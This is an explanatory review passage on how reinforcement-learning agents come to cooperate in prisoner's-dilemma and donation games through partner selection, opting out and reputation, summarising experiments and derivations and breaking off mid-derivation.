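# How partner choice, exclusion and reputation lead learning agents to cooperate

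## Why independent learners defect, and what information about others can change

In a social dilemma, such as littering or tax evasion, each participant gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, yet all of them would do better if everyone cooperated. Biologists, economists and psychologists have long studied such situations through small games with fixed payoffs, and computer scientists now put learning programs, called agents, into the same games. The agents learn by reinforcement, which means that each one tries actions, receives a number as its reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought high rewards. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of several such agents learning at once in a shared environment.

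Agents that learn only from their own payoffs usually end up defecting, or acting selfishly, when they are paired at random. Researchers have tried to change this by giving the agents information about one another and some way to use it. In some experiments, an agent can choose its partner or leave a bad one. In others, it can see how a stranger has treated other agents.

### Two games

The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players who choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave their agents these payoffs:

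| Own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Defecting always earns one point more than cooperating. It earns 4 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the game played once, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Two players also cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other, because 3 + 3 exceeds 4 + 0.

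In the donation game, a player can give another player a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. If both players decide at once whether to donate, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets b − c if both donate, a lone donor gets −c, a lone recipient gets b, and both get 0 if neither donates. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this version. With b = 3 and c = 1, the four payoffs are 2, −1, 3 and 0, and adding 1 to each gives the 3, 0, 4 and 1 in the table above. Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change how cooperating compares with defecting, so any result in terms of b and c also applies to that table.

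The choice of payoffs matters once agents can be left out of the game. Under the payoffs 3, 0, 4, 1, even a pair of defectors earns something, so an agent always prefers playing to sitting out. In the donation version, being exploited is worse than sitting out.

### How a learner arrives at defection

Q-learning is a simple and much-used learning rule. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s, where the state is whatever it can observe before acting. After each round it corrects the estimate for the action it took:

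Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much weight later rewards get. Suppose the estimate for defecting is 2, α is 0.1 and γ is 0. If the agent and its partner both defect and the agent receives 1, its estimate moves a tenth of the way from 2 to 1 and becomes 1.9.

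An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never discover a better one, so it has to explore. Under the ε-greedy rule, it usually takes the action with the highest estimate but, with a small probability ε, picks an action at random. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of each action rises smoothly with its estimate, and a "temperature" controls how often the agent chooses actions with lower estimates.

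An independent learner applies all this as if the other agents were a fixed part of its environment. But they are learning too, so the environment changes. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, point out that Q-learning therefore loses the guarantee of convergence it has in an unchanging environment.

An agent that observes nothing about its partner learns to defect. Let p be the chance that the partner cooperates. Cooperating earns 3p on average, and defecting earns 4p + (1 − p), which is 1 + 3p. Whatever p is, defecting earns 1 more, which is the cost c. The agent's estimates therefore come to favour defection as they approach these averages. The partner learns to defect in the same way, so p falls. Both actions then earn less, but defection is still better. Exploration doesn't help at that point, because a single cooperative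 move against a defector earns 0. *Learned Collusion* (2023) describes this trap, in which occasional experiments against a partner that mostly defects confirm that defecting is best.

A larger population does not help if partners meet at random. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi trained Q-learners this way as a control condition, and over 14 runs the agents quickly learned to defect and never found a cooperative strategy. Their explanation is that without informed selection each meeting stands alone, so cooperating now earns nothing later. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, prove a version of this for a different learner, one that adjusts its probability x of cooperating directly instead of estimating values. If agents switch partners every round, and an episode lasts two rounds, the average change in x is

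dx/dt = −4αc x²(1 − x)²

which is negative for every x between 0 and 1. The population slides to pure defection from any starting mixture. The same holds if partners always stay together, but only because the agents in this model do not observe past moves. A partner that cannot see a defection cannot answer it.

### Learners that cooperate anyway

Independent learners do not always defect, and most exceptions come from the learning process itself. Goll and colleagues had two Q-learners with Boltzmann exploration play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. In one run, the agents began with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and cooperated for about two million rounds, long enough to look stable. Cooperation then collapsed, and the agents oscillated endlessly. Cooperation lasted so long because a learner updates its estimate only for the action it has just taken, and each agent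 defected so rarely that its estimate of defection's value stayed badly out of date.

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) describes a related effect in ε-greedy learners that have no memory of past play. While both cooperate, each learns that cooperation pays well. Then one tries defecting and finds that it pays even better. The other soon defects too, and the value of defecting drops. Both then return to cooperating, because their estimates for cooperation are still high, neither having been updated since they stopped. The cycle can sustain itself if ε is below a threshold, which in the notation used here is 1 − √(c/b). For b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is about 0.42, far above the 0.05 that Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi used for play.

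Two memoryless Q-learners may well cooperate much of the time in the standard game, given favourable starting values. The proof assumes that both start with identical estimates, and this cooperation disappears if the algorithm updates both actions at the same speed. It also requires the two learners' errors to coincide. This is less likely when agents draw a new partner every round, which may partly explain why random matching so reliably ends in defection.

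Cooperative equilibria also exist when the same two players meet indefinitely and can react to past moves, although *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) calls them notoriously hard to reach for learners that maximise their own reward. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learners can move from constant defection to cooperation if their initial estimates are high enough. The learners end up playing win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after both players made the same move and defects after they made different ones. However, the two players in the proof share a single table of estimates, so they always change strategy at the same time, whereas two separate learners may not.

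### What one remembered move allows

Suppose an agent can see only its partner's last move. That move was either cooperation or defection, and the agent can respond to each in two ways, which makes four strategies.

| Strategy | Partner last cooperated | Partner last defected |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect |
| Tit-for-Tat | Cooperate | Defect |
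| Reverse Tit-for-Tat | Defect | Cooperate |

Win-stay, lose-shift is missing because it also depends on the agent's own last move.

The partner may have made that last move against this agent or against somebody else, and this difference separates two kinds of reciprocity. In direct reciprocity, agents respond to their own experience with a partner. In indirect reciprocity, they respond to the partner's reputation, so the same two individuals need never meet again, as *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* stresses. Tit-for-Tat is direct reciprocity between two players who stay together, but it becomes indirect when agents change partners and can see one another's last moves, because it then rewards and punishes conduct towards third parties.

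An observer who sees only a single move cannot tell whether an agent defected against a cheat or against a cooperator. More elaborate systems therefore have an assessment rule, which observers use to give the agent a good or bad reputation based on its action.

### How much assortment cooperation needs

Cooperators do better when they meet one another more often than they would by chance, which is called assortment. *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* defines it as r, the probability that a cooperator meets a cooperator minus the probability that a defector meets a cooperator.

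In the donation game, a cooperator earns b times its chance of meeting a cooperator, minus c. A defector earns b times its own chance of meeting a cooperator. Cooperators earn more when rb > c, where r is the cooperator's chance minus the defector's. With b = 3 and c = 1, r must exceed one third.

Under the payoffs 3, 0, 4, 1, defectors who meet cooperators 30 per cent of the time earn 1.9 on average. Cooperators earn more than that only if they meet one another more than 63.3 per cent of the time. They earn 1.8 at 60 per cent and 2.1 at 70 per cent. Under random matching, cooperators and defectors meet cooperators equally often, so r is zero and cooperators earn exactly c less than defectors.

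Biologists call this inequality Hamilton's rule and use r for genetic relatedness, but *Evolution of Cooperation* notes that r only has to express how likely individuals are to meet others of their own type. *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* simulates individuals that form groups by moving. Cooperators increased when rb exceeded c, as the rule predicts, with r measured in the groups that emerged.

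These calculations compare fixed cooperators with fixed defectors. A learner, by contrast, will come to favour cooperation only if its own cooperating changes whom it meets or how they treat it. Russell and colleagues work out what this requires under Out-for-Tat, a rule that keeps pairs together only after both have cooperated. Over two rounds, cooperating in the first brings a better partner in the second, and the gain is b times the variance of cooperation probabilities across the population. Cooperation grows on average only if that gain exceeds 2c, the cost of cooperating in both rounds. If all agents are equally cooperative, the variance is zero and there is nothing to gain by keeping one partner over another.

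The variance of a probability cannot exceed one quarter, so b must be more than 8c. The paper gives the bound as 4c, but its own formula implies 8c. The standard game, with b = 3c, does not meet this condition over two rounds, but longer episodes make the condition easier to meet because a good partnership brings benefits for longer.

### Four uses of information

Agents can use what they know about others to choose partners or leave them. An agent that chooses its partner compares the candidates before play and picks the one it prefers, so cooperators may get more games and better partners. An agent can leave a partner based only on its own experience of the last round, without any public record, and then draw a new one.

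When agents judge partners by reputation, matching can stay random. An agent helps partners in good standing and refuses the others, so defectors meet cooperators as often as anyone else does but gain little from them.

Sorting by tag relies on a visible marker, such as group membership, that need not reveal anything about past conduct. It helps cooperators only to the extent that the marker correlates with cooperation, since defectors may carry it too. Many real cues are more informative than an uninformative label but less informative than a full record of behaviour. *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* covers such cues, with players who select partners by partly informative signs of type.

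### Who supplied the reward

In each of these experiments, it matters whether the agents learned only from the game's payoffs or the designer added other incentives, as designers often do. Anastassacos and colleagues describe earlier work in which agents weighed their payoffs against a preference for equal outcomes, or earned a bonus for actions that influenced others. In their own experiments, agents received only the payoffs of the dilemma.

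If a designer rewards agents for having a good reputation and they then cooperate, the reward partly explains their cooperation. A reputation system without such a reward may not be enough. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* finds that plain Q-learners converge to undesirable equilibria even when reputations are available, and then explores ways to steer them away from those equilibria.

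The designer also chooses the optimistic starting estimates and the rule that lets agents pick their partners, so these are not entirely different from an engineered reward. But unlike an engineered reward, they don't change the agent's goal. And where many parties run their own agents, nobody may be able to impose an engineered reward on all of them.

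## Choosing partners by their last known move

When agents are matched at random, cooperating brings an agent no later benefit. Anastassacos and colleagues changed this by letting their Q-learners see every agent's last move and choose whom to play. Most of the agents learned to cooperate without any engineered reward.

### How the experiment worked

Twenty agents played the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1. In each round, every agent took a turn selecting one of the other 19 and playing it once. The selected agent could not refuse, and several agents could select the same one. Each agent therefore played at least one game per round, and two on average.

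Each agent used two neural networks in place of a table of Q-values. The selection network took in the last move of each of the other 19 agents and estimated the value of choosing each of them. The playing network took in only the current partner's last move and estimated the value of cooperating and of defecting. It could therefore learn only the four strategies possible with one remembered move. Its input did not include the agent's own last move, so the agent could not adjust its play to its own record.

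Choosing a partner earned no reward, so an agent learned whom to choose only from the games that followed. Both networks followed the ε-greedy rule, with ε at 0.1 for choosing partners and 0.05 for choosing moves. After each episode (a series of rounds), the agents discarded their stored experience so that they always trained on the others' current behavior.

### From finding victims to Tit-for-Tat

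At first the selection networks were untrained, so agents in effect chose partners at random, and defection won for the same reason it does under random matching. Mutual defection rose for about 2,500 episodes.

Agents then learned to choose good partners before they learned to play well. A defector earns 1 when it picks another defector and 4 when it picks a cooperator, so the agents first used partner choice to find and exploit those whose last move was cooperation. From about episode 2,500, exploitation rose and mutual defection fell steeply, although most agents still defected as before. Cooperators were picked far more often than other agents but earned about the same, because a cooperator gets 0 from each exploiter that picks it.

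Cooperators were chosen more often, which gave them more games to learn from. When an exploiter selected a cooperator, the exploiter's last move was usually a defection, and the cooperator could discover through exploration that defecting back earned 1 instead of 0. When another cooperator selected it, cooperating earned 3 and left cooperation as its last known move. An agent that learns both responses plays Tit-for-Tat. This process can begin only if some agents cooperate, which fits the need for variation that Russell and colleagues derived for their own learners.

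Exploitation began to fall steeply at about episode 5,000. Agents that had just cooperated were increasingly likely to play Tit-for-Tat, so an exploiter that picked one often faced defection and earned 1 instead of 4. With only one visible move, the exploiter could not tell such an agent from an unconditional cooperator. Mutual cooperation rose steadily from episode 7,500, and by episode 10,000 it had overtaken exploitation as the most common outcome. By then, about 90 per cent of selected partners had cooperated in their last game. After roughly 15,000 episodes, a large majority of games ended in mutual cooperation, most agents played something close to Tit-for-Tat, and the population's total reward was at its highest.

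The randomly matched control populations never left the first phase, and letting agents see a partner's last move does not prevent this. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, placed 32 Q-learners on fixed networks and matched each with a random neighbour whose last move it could see. On one standard type of random network, most populations ended in complete mutual defection when any two agents had more than a 20 per cent chance of being neighbours. Sparser networks produced less defection. Son and colleagues attribute this partly to agents with few neighbours meeting the same strategy repeatedly, which gives retaliation time to work.

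### What one defection costs

If all 20 agents have just cooperated and one then defects against a cooperator, the defector earns 4 instead of 3.

In the next round, the agent's record shows a defection. If the other 19 agents all prefer recent cooperators, they select it only when they explore. Each explores one time in ten and then picks this agent with probability 1/19, so it can expect 0.1 selections, compared with one if its record were clean. A game with a cooperator gives a payoff of 3, so losing 0.9 of a selection lowers its expected payoff by 2.7. Defecting would raise its total payoff only if the agent lost less than a third of a selection as a result.

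The agent also loses in the game it chooses for itself if its partner plays Tit-for-Tat, because the partner sees the bad record and defects. The agent then earns at most 1 instead of 3, which brings its total loss to at least 4.7, against a gain of 1.

In the first phase, the same calculation favours defection. Almost every agent choosing a partner is then a defector, and a cooperator earns 0 from a game with a defector, so it loses nothing if it isn't chosen. A good record becomes valuable only when some of the agents who read it cooperate.

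The learners don't do this calculation themselves. An agent can learn that defecting makes it miss out on games only if it experiences missing them. The discount factor of 0.99 helps because it discounts future rewards only slightly.

Retaliation also works against an agent that defects all the time. Every Tit-for-Tat player reads the same public record, so a defector gets the same response from each of them, as if it were playing one Tit-for-Tat partner repeatedly. With payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, always cooperating with such a partner earns 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300 in discounted reward, while always defecting earns 4 + 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 103. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the discount factor exceeds one third. Son and colleagues make the same comparison with their own payoffs and get 20 for cooperating and −19.5 for defecting.

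The experiment depends on retaliation because agents cannot fully exclude defectors. A selected agent cannot refuse to play, so even the least popular defector plays one game every round, against a partner it chooses. If all the other agents cooperated unconditionally, the defector would earn 4 from that game each time.

### Why unconditional cooperators earn the most

Inequality peaked in the third phase, when agents that always cooperated earned clearly more than the rest and those that always defected earned the least. In one run, the two highest earners at episode 7,500 were an agent that always cooperated and one that always defected, and both benefited from better partner selection.

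Tit-for-Tat players earned less than unconditional cooperators because punishing a cheat spoils the punisher's own record, and fewer agents select that player in the next round. By the figures above, defecting back earns the punisher 1 instead of 0, but in a fully cooperative society it then loses about 2.7 in selections. An unconditional cooperator avoids this loss, but it benefits when others make exploitation unprofitable.

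It is therefore surprising that most agents settled on Tit-for-Tat. The learning rule may be part of the reason. In many evolutionary models, individuals copy whoever earns more, so the most profitable strategy spreads. A Q-learner has no information about what others earn and compares only the estimated values of its own actions. Once most partners cooperate, it also rarely meets a recent defector, so it has few chances to revise how it responds to one.

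Anastassacos and colleagues conclude that cooperation depends on enough agents learning to exclude defectors, even at some loss to themselves. They didn't test this by removing the Tit-for-Tat players, but it fits the timing, since mutual cooperation rose along with the number of Tit-for-Tat players while the number of unconditional cooperators changed little.

### Too little exploration and too much

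Exploration has opposite effects early and late in training. Early on, a population of defectors cooperates only when its agents explore. At an exploration rate of 0.05, a defector cooperates in one game out of 40, because half of its random moves are cooperation. Among 20 such agents, the chance that at least one cooperated in its last game is about 40 per cent. At a rate of 0.01, it is about 10 per cent, and the selection networks have much less to learn from. Anastassacos and colleagues found that agents exploring at this lower rate did not reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

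In a cooperative population, a random defection cheats the partner and damages the agent's record. The next Tit-for-Tat player the agent meets will then defect in return, which damages that player's record too. When agents moved at random at a rate of 0.1, the population went through the phases faster but ended up less cooperative.

The best rate depends on the rest of the design. In a later study with a different set-up, which the next part describes, a rate of 0.01 worked well, but 0.05 kept mutual cooperation below 80 per cent.

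### How much the agents need to see

In the 2020 design, every agent knows what every other agent did last. This is rare in real settings, because many interactions are private. Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, therefore asked how much of this information agents need for partner selection. They kept the payoffs and the rule that a selected agent cannot refuse.

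The study began with agents that remembered only the last move each of the others had played against them. Only a defector's victims knew it had defected, so its record did not affect how other agents treated it. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20 per cent. In a population of 30, exploitation became the most common outcome soon after episode 5,000.

In the 2020 design, only the agent that made the selection updated its selection network after a game. When the selected agent also updated its selection network, mutual cooperation rose above 40 per cent without any extra information.

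Leung and colleagues also tested agents that used the public record with a fixed probability and otherwise relied on their own experience. A probability of 0.3 was enough for mutual cooperation to settle at about 85 per cent, and at 0.8 cooperation matched the level reached with full public information.

In the paper's main proposal, the Observer Model, agents keep their own notes instead of sharing a public record. For each game, the program picks one other agent at random to watch and note both players' last moves. Agents use their own notes to choose partners and moves, so two agents may have different records of the same individual. Both players in each game also update their selection networks, so the results reflect that change as well as the use of observers.

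| What agents could learn from | Mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
| Own games only | Below 20% |
| Own games only, with both players updating their selection networks | Above 40% |
| Public record with probability 0.3, otherwise own games | About 85% |
| Own games and one observer per game, 30 agents | Over 90% |
| Own games and one observer per game, 50 agents | About 85% |
| Own games and two observers per game, 50 agents | Over 90% |

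The drop with 50 agents may be due to notes going out of date faster than agents can replace them. In each round, an agent gets on average two new notes from the two games it plays and two more from the one game it watches. If no agent is observed twice, these four notes cover 14 per cent of the other agents in a population of 30, but only 8 per cent in a population of 50. With a second observer, an agent in the larger population gets six notes per round, covering 12 per cent of the others. Leung and colleagues do not offer this explanation, but it matches the direction of their results.

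Under the Observer Model, an agent also selected an average of 4.26 different partners per episode, compared with 1.5 when it knew only its own games. Leung and colleagues suggest that agents with little information keep returning to partners they already know, which leaves them vulnerable when one of those partners changes its strategy.

The Observer Model populations reached cooperation more slowly than those in the 2020 experiment and by a slightly different route. For most of the first 12,500 episodes, exploitation and mutual cooperation were about equally common. Tit-for-Tat then spread, and from about episode 17,000 more than 90 per cent of games ended in mutual cooperation. When Leung and colleagues raised the exploration rate or the learning rate, more agents became unconditional cooperators, and the population was less able to resist defectors. This supports the view that a society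 needs some agents that retaliate, even if unconditional cooperators earn more.

### When more information slows cooperation

More information about partners does not always lead to more cooperation. In another experiment, Son and colleagues let 32 agents choose any partner and varied how many past moves were visible. Mutual cooperation reached similar levels with 1, 5 or 10 visible moves, but it peaked after about 50,000 rounds with one move and about 100,000 with the longer records. Longer records help defectors find agents that will not retaliate, because unconditional cooperators have almost no defections in their histories, while Tit-for-Tat players have some.

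Son and colleagues then added a number identifying each agent's partner to the input of both its networks. With one visible move, mutual cooperation fell below 30 per cent of games. With 5 or 10 visible moves, it stayed above 50 per cent, which was not clearly different from the results without identities.

They attribute the drop to cooperators having more to learn than defectors. Few agents select a defector, so it mostly plays the partner it has chosen and needs to learn only to defect against that one. Many agents select a cooperator, and if it treats each identity separately, it must learn to retaliate against each exploiter. When its only input is a partner's last move, learning to retaliate against one exploiter teaches it to retaliate against all of them. In the 2020 experiment, the selection network could in effect recognise individuals, because each agent had a fixed place in its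 input. The playing network could not, which may have helped cooperation to emerge.

### What these experiments leave untested

In both the 2020 experiment and the Observer Model, a selected agent must play. Allowing agents to refuse would make exclusion complete, but an agent would have an immediate reason to refuse only if some games were worse than sitting out, as they are under the donation game's payoffs. Separate experiments study opting out, where an agent leaves a partner after a bad game.

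The records in both experiments are also accurate, because observers never misremember or lie about what an agent did. Deception is still possible without false reports. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, point out that if only the last move counts, an agent could cooperate now and then to attract a partner and then exploit it. The agents in the 2020 experiment could not learn this as a deliberate plan, since their playing networks did not take in their own last move. The experiment therefore cannot show whether partner selection would withstand agents that deceive this way.

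Every game in both experiments has two players, so a defection punishes only one agent. In a larger group that shares a resource, an agent that stops contributing because one member cheated also harms the members who cooperated. Leung and colleagues propose studying such games next, along with third-party recommendations and networks in which agents can observe only their neighbours.

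## Leaving a partner: games with the option of opting out

The agents in the 2020 experiment could see the whole population when they chose partners. Opting out requires much less information, because an agent judges only its current partner and, if it leaves, gets a new one at random. This differs only slightly from random matching.

Researchers had found cooperation in games with opting out, both in experiments with people and in mathematical models. But the models assumed that every player follows Out-for-Tat, staying with a partner who cooperated and leaving one who defected. *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Leung and Turrini, 2024) instead let agents learn when to leave.

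### Stay or leave

Twenty Q-learners played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earned 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 5, and the cooperator earned 0. The temptation to defect is stronger than it would be if the defector earned 4, because defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points over cooperating instead of 1.

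An episode had 20 rounds, each with two steps. In the first step, each agent saw its partner's last move and chose to stay or leave. If either agent left, both went into a pool, where the program paired agents at random. In the second step, each agent saw its current partner's last move and chose whether to cooperate or defect.

An agent therefore knew only a new partner's last move. An agent that had just cheated could leave its victim, but its next partner would know that it had cheated.

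Each agent faced only four situations, one for each combination of its partner's last move (cooperation or defection) and which of the two steps it was at. As in the 2020 experiment, agents earned rewards only from the games. The discount factor was 1, agents explored by the Boltzmann rule, and pairs carried over from one episode to the next.

Besides Out-for-Tat, an agent could learn to always stay, to always leave, or to follow reverse Out-for-Tat, which means leaving cooperators and staying with defectors.

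### How cooperation developed

When Leung and Turrini matched the agents at random as a control, defection quickly took over. When agents could opt out, they also learned to defect in the first 500 episodes, and they changed partners most of the time.

From episode 500 to 3,000, more agents learned to stay, either always or by following Out-for-Tat. Defection was still the most common outcome, but mutual cooperation was rising because a few cooperators and Tit-for-Tat players had found one another and stayed together. In the one run that Leung and Turrini examined agent by agent, some pairs had done this by episode 100. Each member earned 60 points in that episode, or 3 in every round.

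Out-for-Tat became the most common rule for leaving between episodes 3,000 and 20,000, with unconditional staying second. Large numbers of agents started learning to cooperate only then, and by episode 20,000 mutual cooperation had overtaken mutual defection. Tit-for-Tat kept spreading, and by episode 100,000 nearly 80 per cent of agents cooperated. In longer runs, up to episode 200,000, this share levelled off at about 85 per cent. Populations of 40 and 60 agents gave practically the same results.

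By the end, about 20 per cent of agents changed partners in a typical round, and most of the decisions to leave came from agents that always defected. A defector whose partner also defects has good reason to look for a new one. In the run examined agent by agent, only two of the 20 agents were still always defecting at episode 100,000.

### Why agents learn to leave before they learn to retaliate

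Out-for-Tat is useful to both cooperators and defectors. A defector earns 5 from a cooperator and 1 from another defector, while a cooperator earns 3 from another cooperator and 0 from a defector. Either type does better by keeping a partner who cooperates and risks little by replacing one who defects. An agent can therefore learn Out-for-Tat while it is still a defector, and many did so in the first phase. The agents in the 2020 experiment also learned Out-for-Tat before they learned to cooperate.

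Tit-for-Tat is harder to learn because half of it is cooperating with a cooperator, which means giving up 2 points immediately. The agent recovers them only if the partner stays and keeps cooperating. In the first phase, partners usually left whatever the agent did, so it rarely recovered the points.

Defecting becomes less attractive once Out-for-Tat is common. Suppose an agent has a partner who will cooperate and stay for 20 rounds as long as the agent cooperates too. Cooperating throughout earns 60 points. Defecting in the first round earns 5 points and sends the agent back to the pool, so it comes out ahead only if the remaining 19 rounds bring more than 55 points. That is about 2.9 per round, almost as much as the 3 that mutual cooperation earns.

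A defector is unlikely to do that well in the pool. The pool contains only agents whose pairs have just broken up, so in a mostly cooperative population it holds defectors and the partners who have just left them. If a defector met only other defectors after its one success, it would earn 5 + 19 = 24.

Leaving doesn't always protect the victim. If everyone in a population of 20 follows Out-for-Tat and only one agent defects, only that agent's pair breaks up. The pool then contains just the defector and its victim, so the program pairs them again, which Leung and Turrini mention the rules allow. If the victim cooperates unconditionally, the defector can earn 5 in every round. If the victim plays Tit-for-Tat, the defector earns 5 once and then 1 per round. Leung and Turrini regard Tit-for-Tat as the best check on defectors. The small pool is one reason why a population that can leave still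 needs agents that retaliate.

### What it costs to learn the rule

To measure how having to discover Out-for-Tat affected the agents, Leung and Turrini reran the experiment with the rule imposed. Defectors still dominated at first, but mutual cooperation then grew faster, mutual defection fell and levelled off sooner, and by the end more than 80 per cent of agents cooperated. The final level of cooperation was similar in both experiments, so having to learn the rule mainly delayed cooperation.

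Many agents in the learned populations stayed with defectors too, perhaps because agents in a cooperative population have few chances to learn that this is a mistake. *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, by Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, studies agents that rewire their ties on networks. Out-for-Tat again became dominant, but cooperation was complete only once unconditional staying had disappeared.

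The result may also depend on how the agents explore. Under the Boltzmann rule, an agent that has learned that staying is much better will almost never leave by accident. Under the ε-greedy rule, with the rate of 0.05 that Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi used for play, each agent would leave by accident in an average of one round in 40. Even if both agents wanted to stay, they would then have a 64 per cent chance of breaking up at least once in 20 rounds. Leung and Turrini suspected that this kind of exploration might harm cooperation but left the test to future work.

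### Meeting a stranger with no record

In the 2024 design, agents can see a new partner's last move. Leung and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming that interactions happen in public. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) removed this information in *Defection at First Sight*, so agents knew nothing about a new partner. If the program paired the same two agents again, they did not remember each other.

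This should favour an agent that cheats and moves on, because its next partner cannot know what it did. To give agents a way to respond, Russell and colleagues had each one learn one policy for the first round with a partner and another for all later rounds. Each agent chose whether to stay or leave after each game instead of before it, so it had always seen at least one of its partner's moves. The payoffs and the population size were the same as in 2024.

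Agents learned to defect at first meetings within about 100 episodes. Most then learned to stay after the first round, since a new partner would almost certainly defect. Others learned reverse Out-for-Tat, staying with a partner who had defected in the first round and leaving one who had cooperated. Leaving let them look for another cooperator to exploit, one who didn't know what they had done. When hardly anyone cooperates at first meetings, reverse Out-for-Tat produces nearly the same behaviour as always staying.

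Cooperation in later rounds took much longer to develop. Between episodes 10,000 and 100,000, Out-for-Tat became the dominant rule for established partnerships. Over the next 900,000 episodes, Tit-for-Tat and unconditional cooperation replaced defection in those partnerships. By episode 5 million, cooperation had reached 75 per cent and was stable. The typical agent defected against a stranger, stayed with that partner, and then cooperated.

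The 2024 agents needed 100,000 episodes to reach nearly 80 per cent cooperation, so taking away one visible move reduced cooperation slightly and made learning about 50 times slower.

A partnership that begins with mutual defection also needs a player to forgive before cooperation can start. Two Tit-for-Tat players would each answer the other's opening defection by defecting, and could keep doing so. Two agents that cooperate unconditionally from the second round on earn 1 in the first round and 3 in every later round. The populations contained both strategies, and Russell and colleagues describe the agents as forgiving the initial defection.

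### Why a hazing period deters exploiters

Game theorists call an opening stretch of defection a hazing period. It lowers an agent's payoff at the start of every new partnership, so an agent that keeps one partner takes this loss only once.

If strangers cooperated immediately, an exploiter could defect, earn 5, leave and do the same to a new partner, averaging 5 per round. If strangers instead defected in the first round and cooperated from the second, the exploiter would earn 1 and then 5 before leaving. Its average would fall to 3, the same as for steady cooperation. If strangers defected for the first two rounds, it would earn 1, 1 and 5, an average of about 2.3.

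One round of hazing is therefore only just enough, and over a fixed 20 rounds it falls slightly short, because the exploiter earns 60 while an agent that stays and cooperates after the first round earns 1 + 19 × 3 = 58. This agrees with a theoretical result that Russell and colleagues cite for two players who restart their relationship whenever one deviates. With these payoffs, no cooperative equilibrium exists if the planned sequence is only two moves long.

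In a population, the exploiter's payoff depends on how many of the available partners cooperate. Let q be the share of new partners who cooperate in the second round, and suppose the rest defect. The exploiter earns 1 in the first round and 1 + 4q on average in the second, or 1 + 2q per round. This equals 3 only if every new partner cooperates, and it is 2 if half of them do. In the run that Russell and colleagues followed in detail, the cooperators had all paired up by episode 5 million, which left the remaining defectors to exploit one another.

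Hazing also lowers the payoffs of honest agents. When a good partnership breaks up by accident, both members have to go through the mutual defection again, and each loses 2 points compared with cooperating from the start.

Russell and colleagues also gave agents a third policy, so that they could act differently in the first round, the second round and all later rounds. Agents learned to defect in the first two rounds, and most cooperated from the third. The longer hazing should deter exploiters more strongly, yet mutual cooperation reached only about 60 per cent after 10 million episodes. Russell and colleagues suggest that with more possible strategies and frequent changes of partner, agents find it harder to tell which behaviour brings more reward in the long run.

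These results seem to conflict with those of Leung and colleagues, whose agents also relied on their own experience but whose mutual cooperation stayed below 20 per cent. The difference may arise because their agents had to play whoever selected them, so a defector could keep returning to its victims, whereas an agent that can opt out can end the relationship. The experiments also differ in payoffs, exploration rule and length of training, so comparing them cannot establish whether the option to leave explains the difference.

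### Why cooperation needs a varied population

The policy-gradient analysis behind the variance condition given earlier explains mathematically why leaving defectors can make cooperation pay. Each learner raises or lowers x, its probability of cooperating, after each episode according to the payoffs that followed each action. The game is the donation game with c added to every payoff:

| Own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
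|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b | 0 |
| Defect | b + c | c |

With b = 3 and c = 1, these are the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1.

Consider an episode of two rounds in which all agents follow Out-for-Tat. This rule is fixed, and agents learn only how often to cooperate. Let m and V be the mean and variance, across agents, of the probability of cooperating.

In the first round, the agent's partner is drawn at random from the population and cooperates with probability m whatever the agent does. Cooperating therefore lowers the agent's payoff in that round by c.

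If the agent defected, its partner leaves, and the agent draws a new one that cooperates with probability m. If the agent cooperated, it keeps a partner that also cooperated and replaces one that defected. More cooperative partners are therefore more likely to stay.

To see how much the filter helps, take a partner that cooperates with probability y. It stays with probability y and then cooperates again with probability y, which contributes y². Averaged over the population, this is the mean of y². With probability 1 − m, the first partner defected, and its replacement cooperates with probability m. The chance that the second-round partner cooperates is therefore

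mean of y² + (1 − m)m = m + V

because the variance V is the mean of y² minus m². Cooperating in the first round raises the chance of meeting a cooperator in the second by exactly V, which is worth bV.

The second round has no future, so cooperating there simply costs c. The agent uses the same x in both rounds, and its learning adds up the effects of both:

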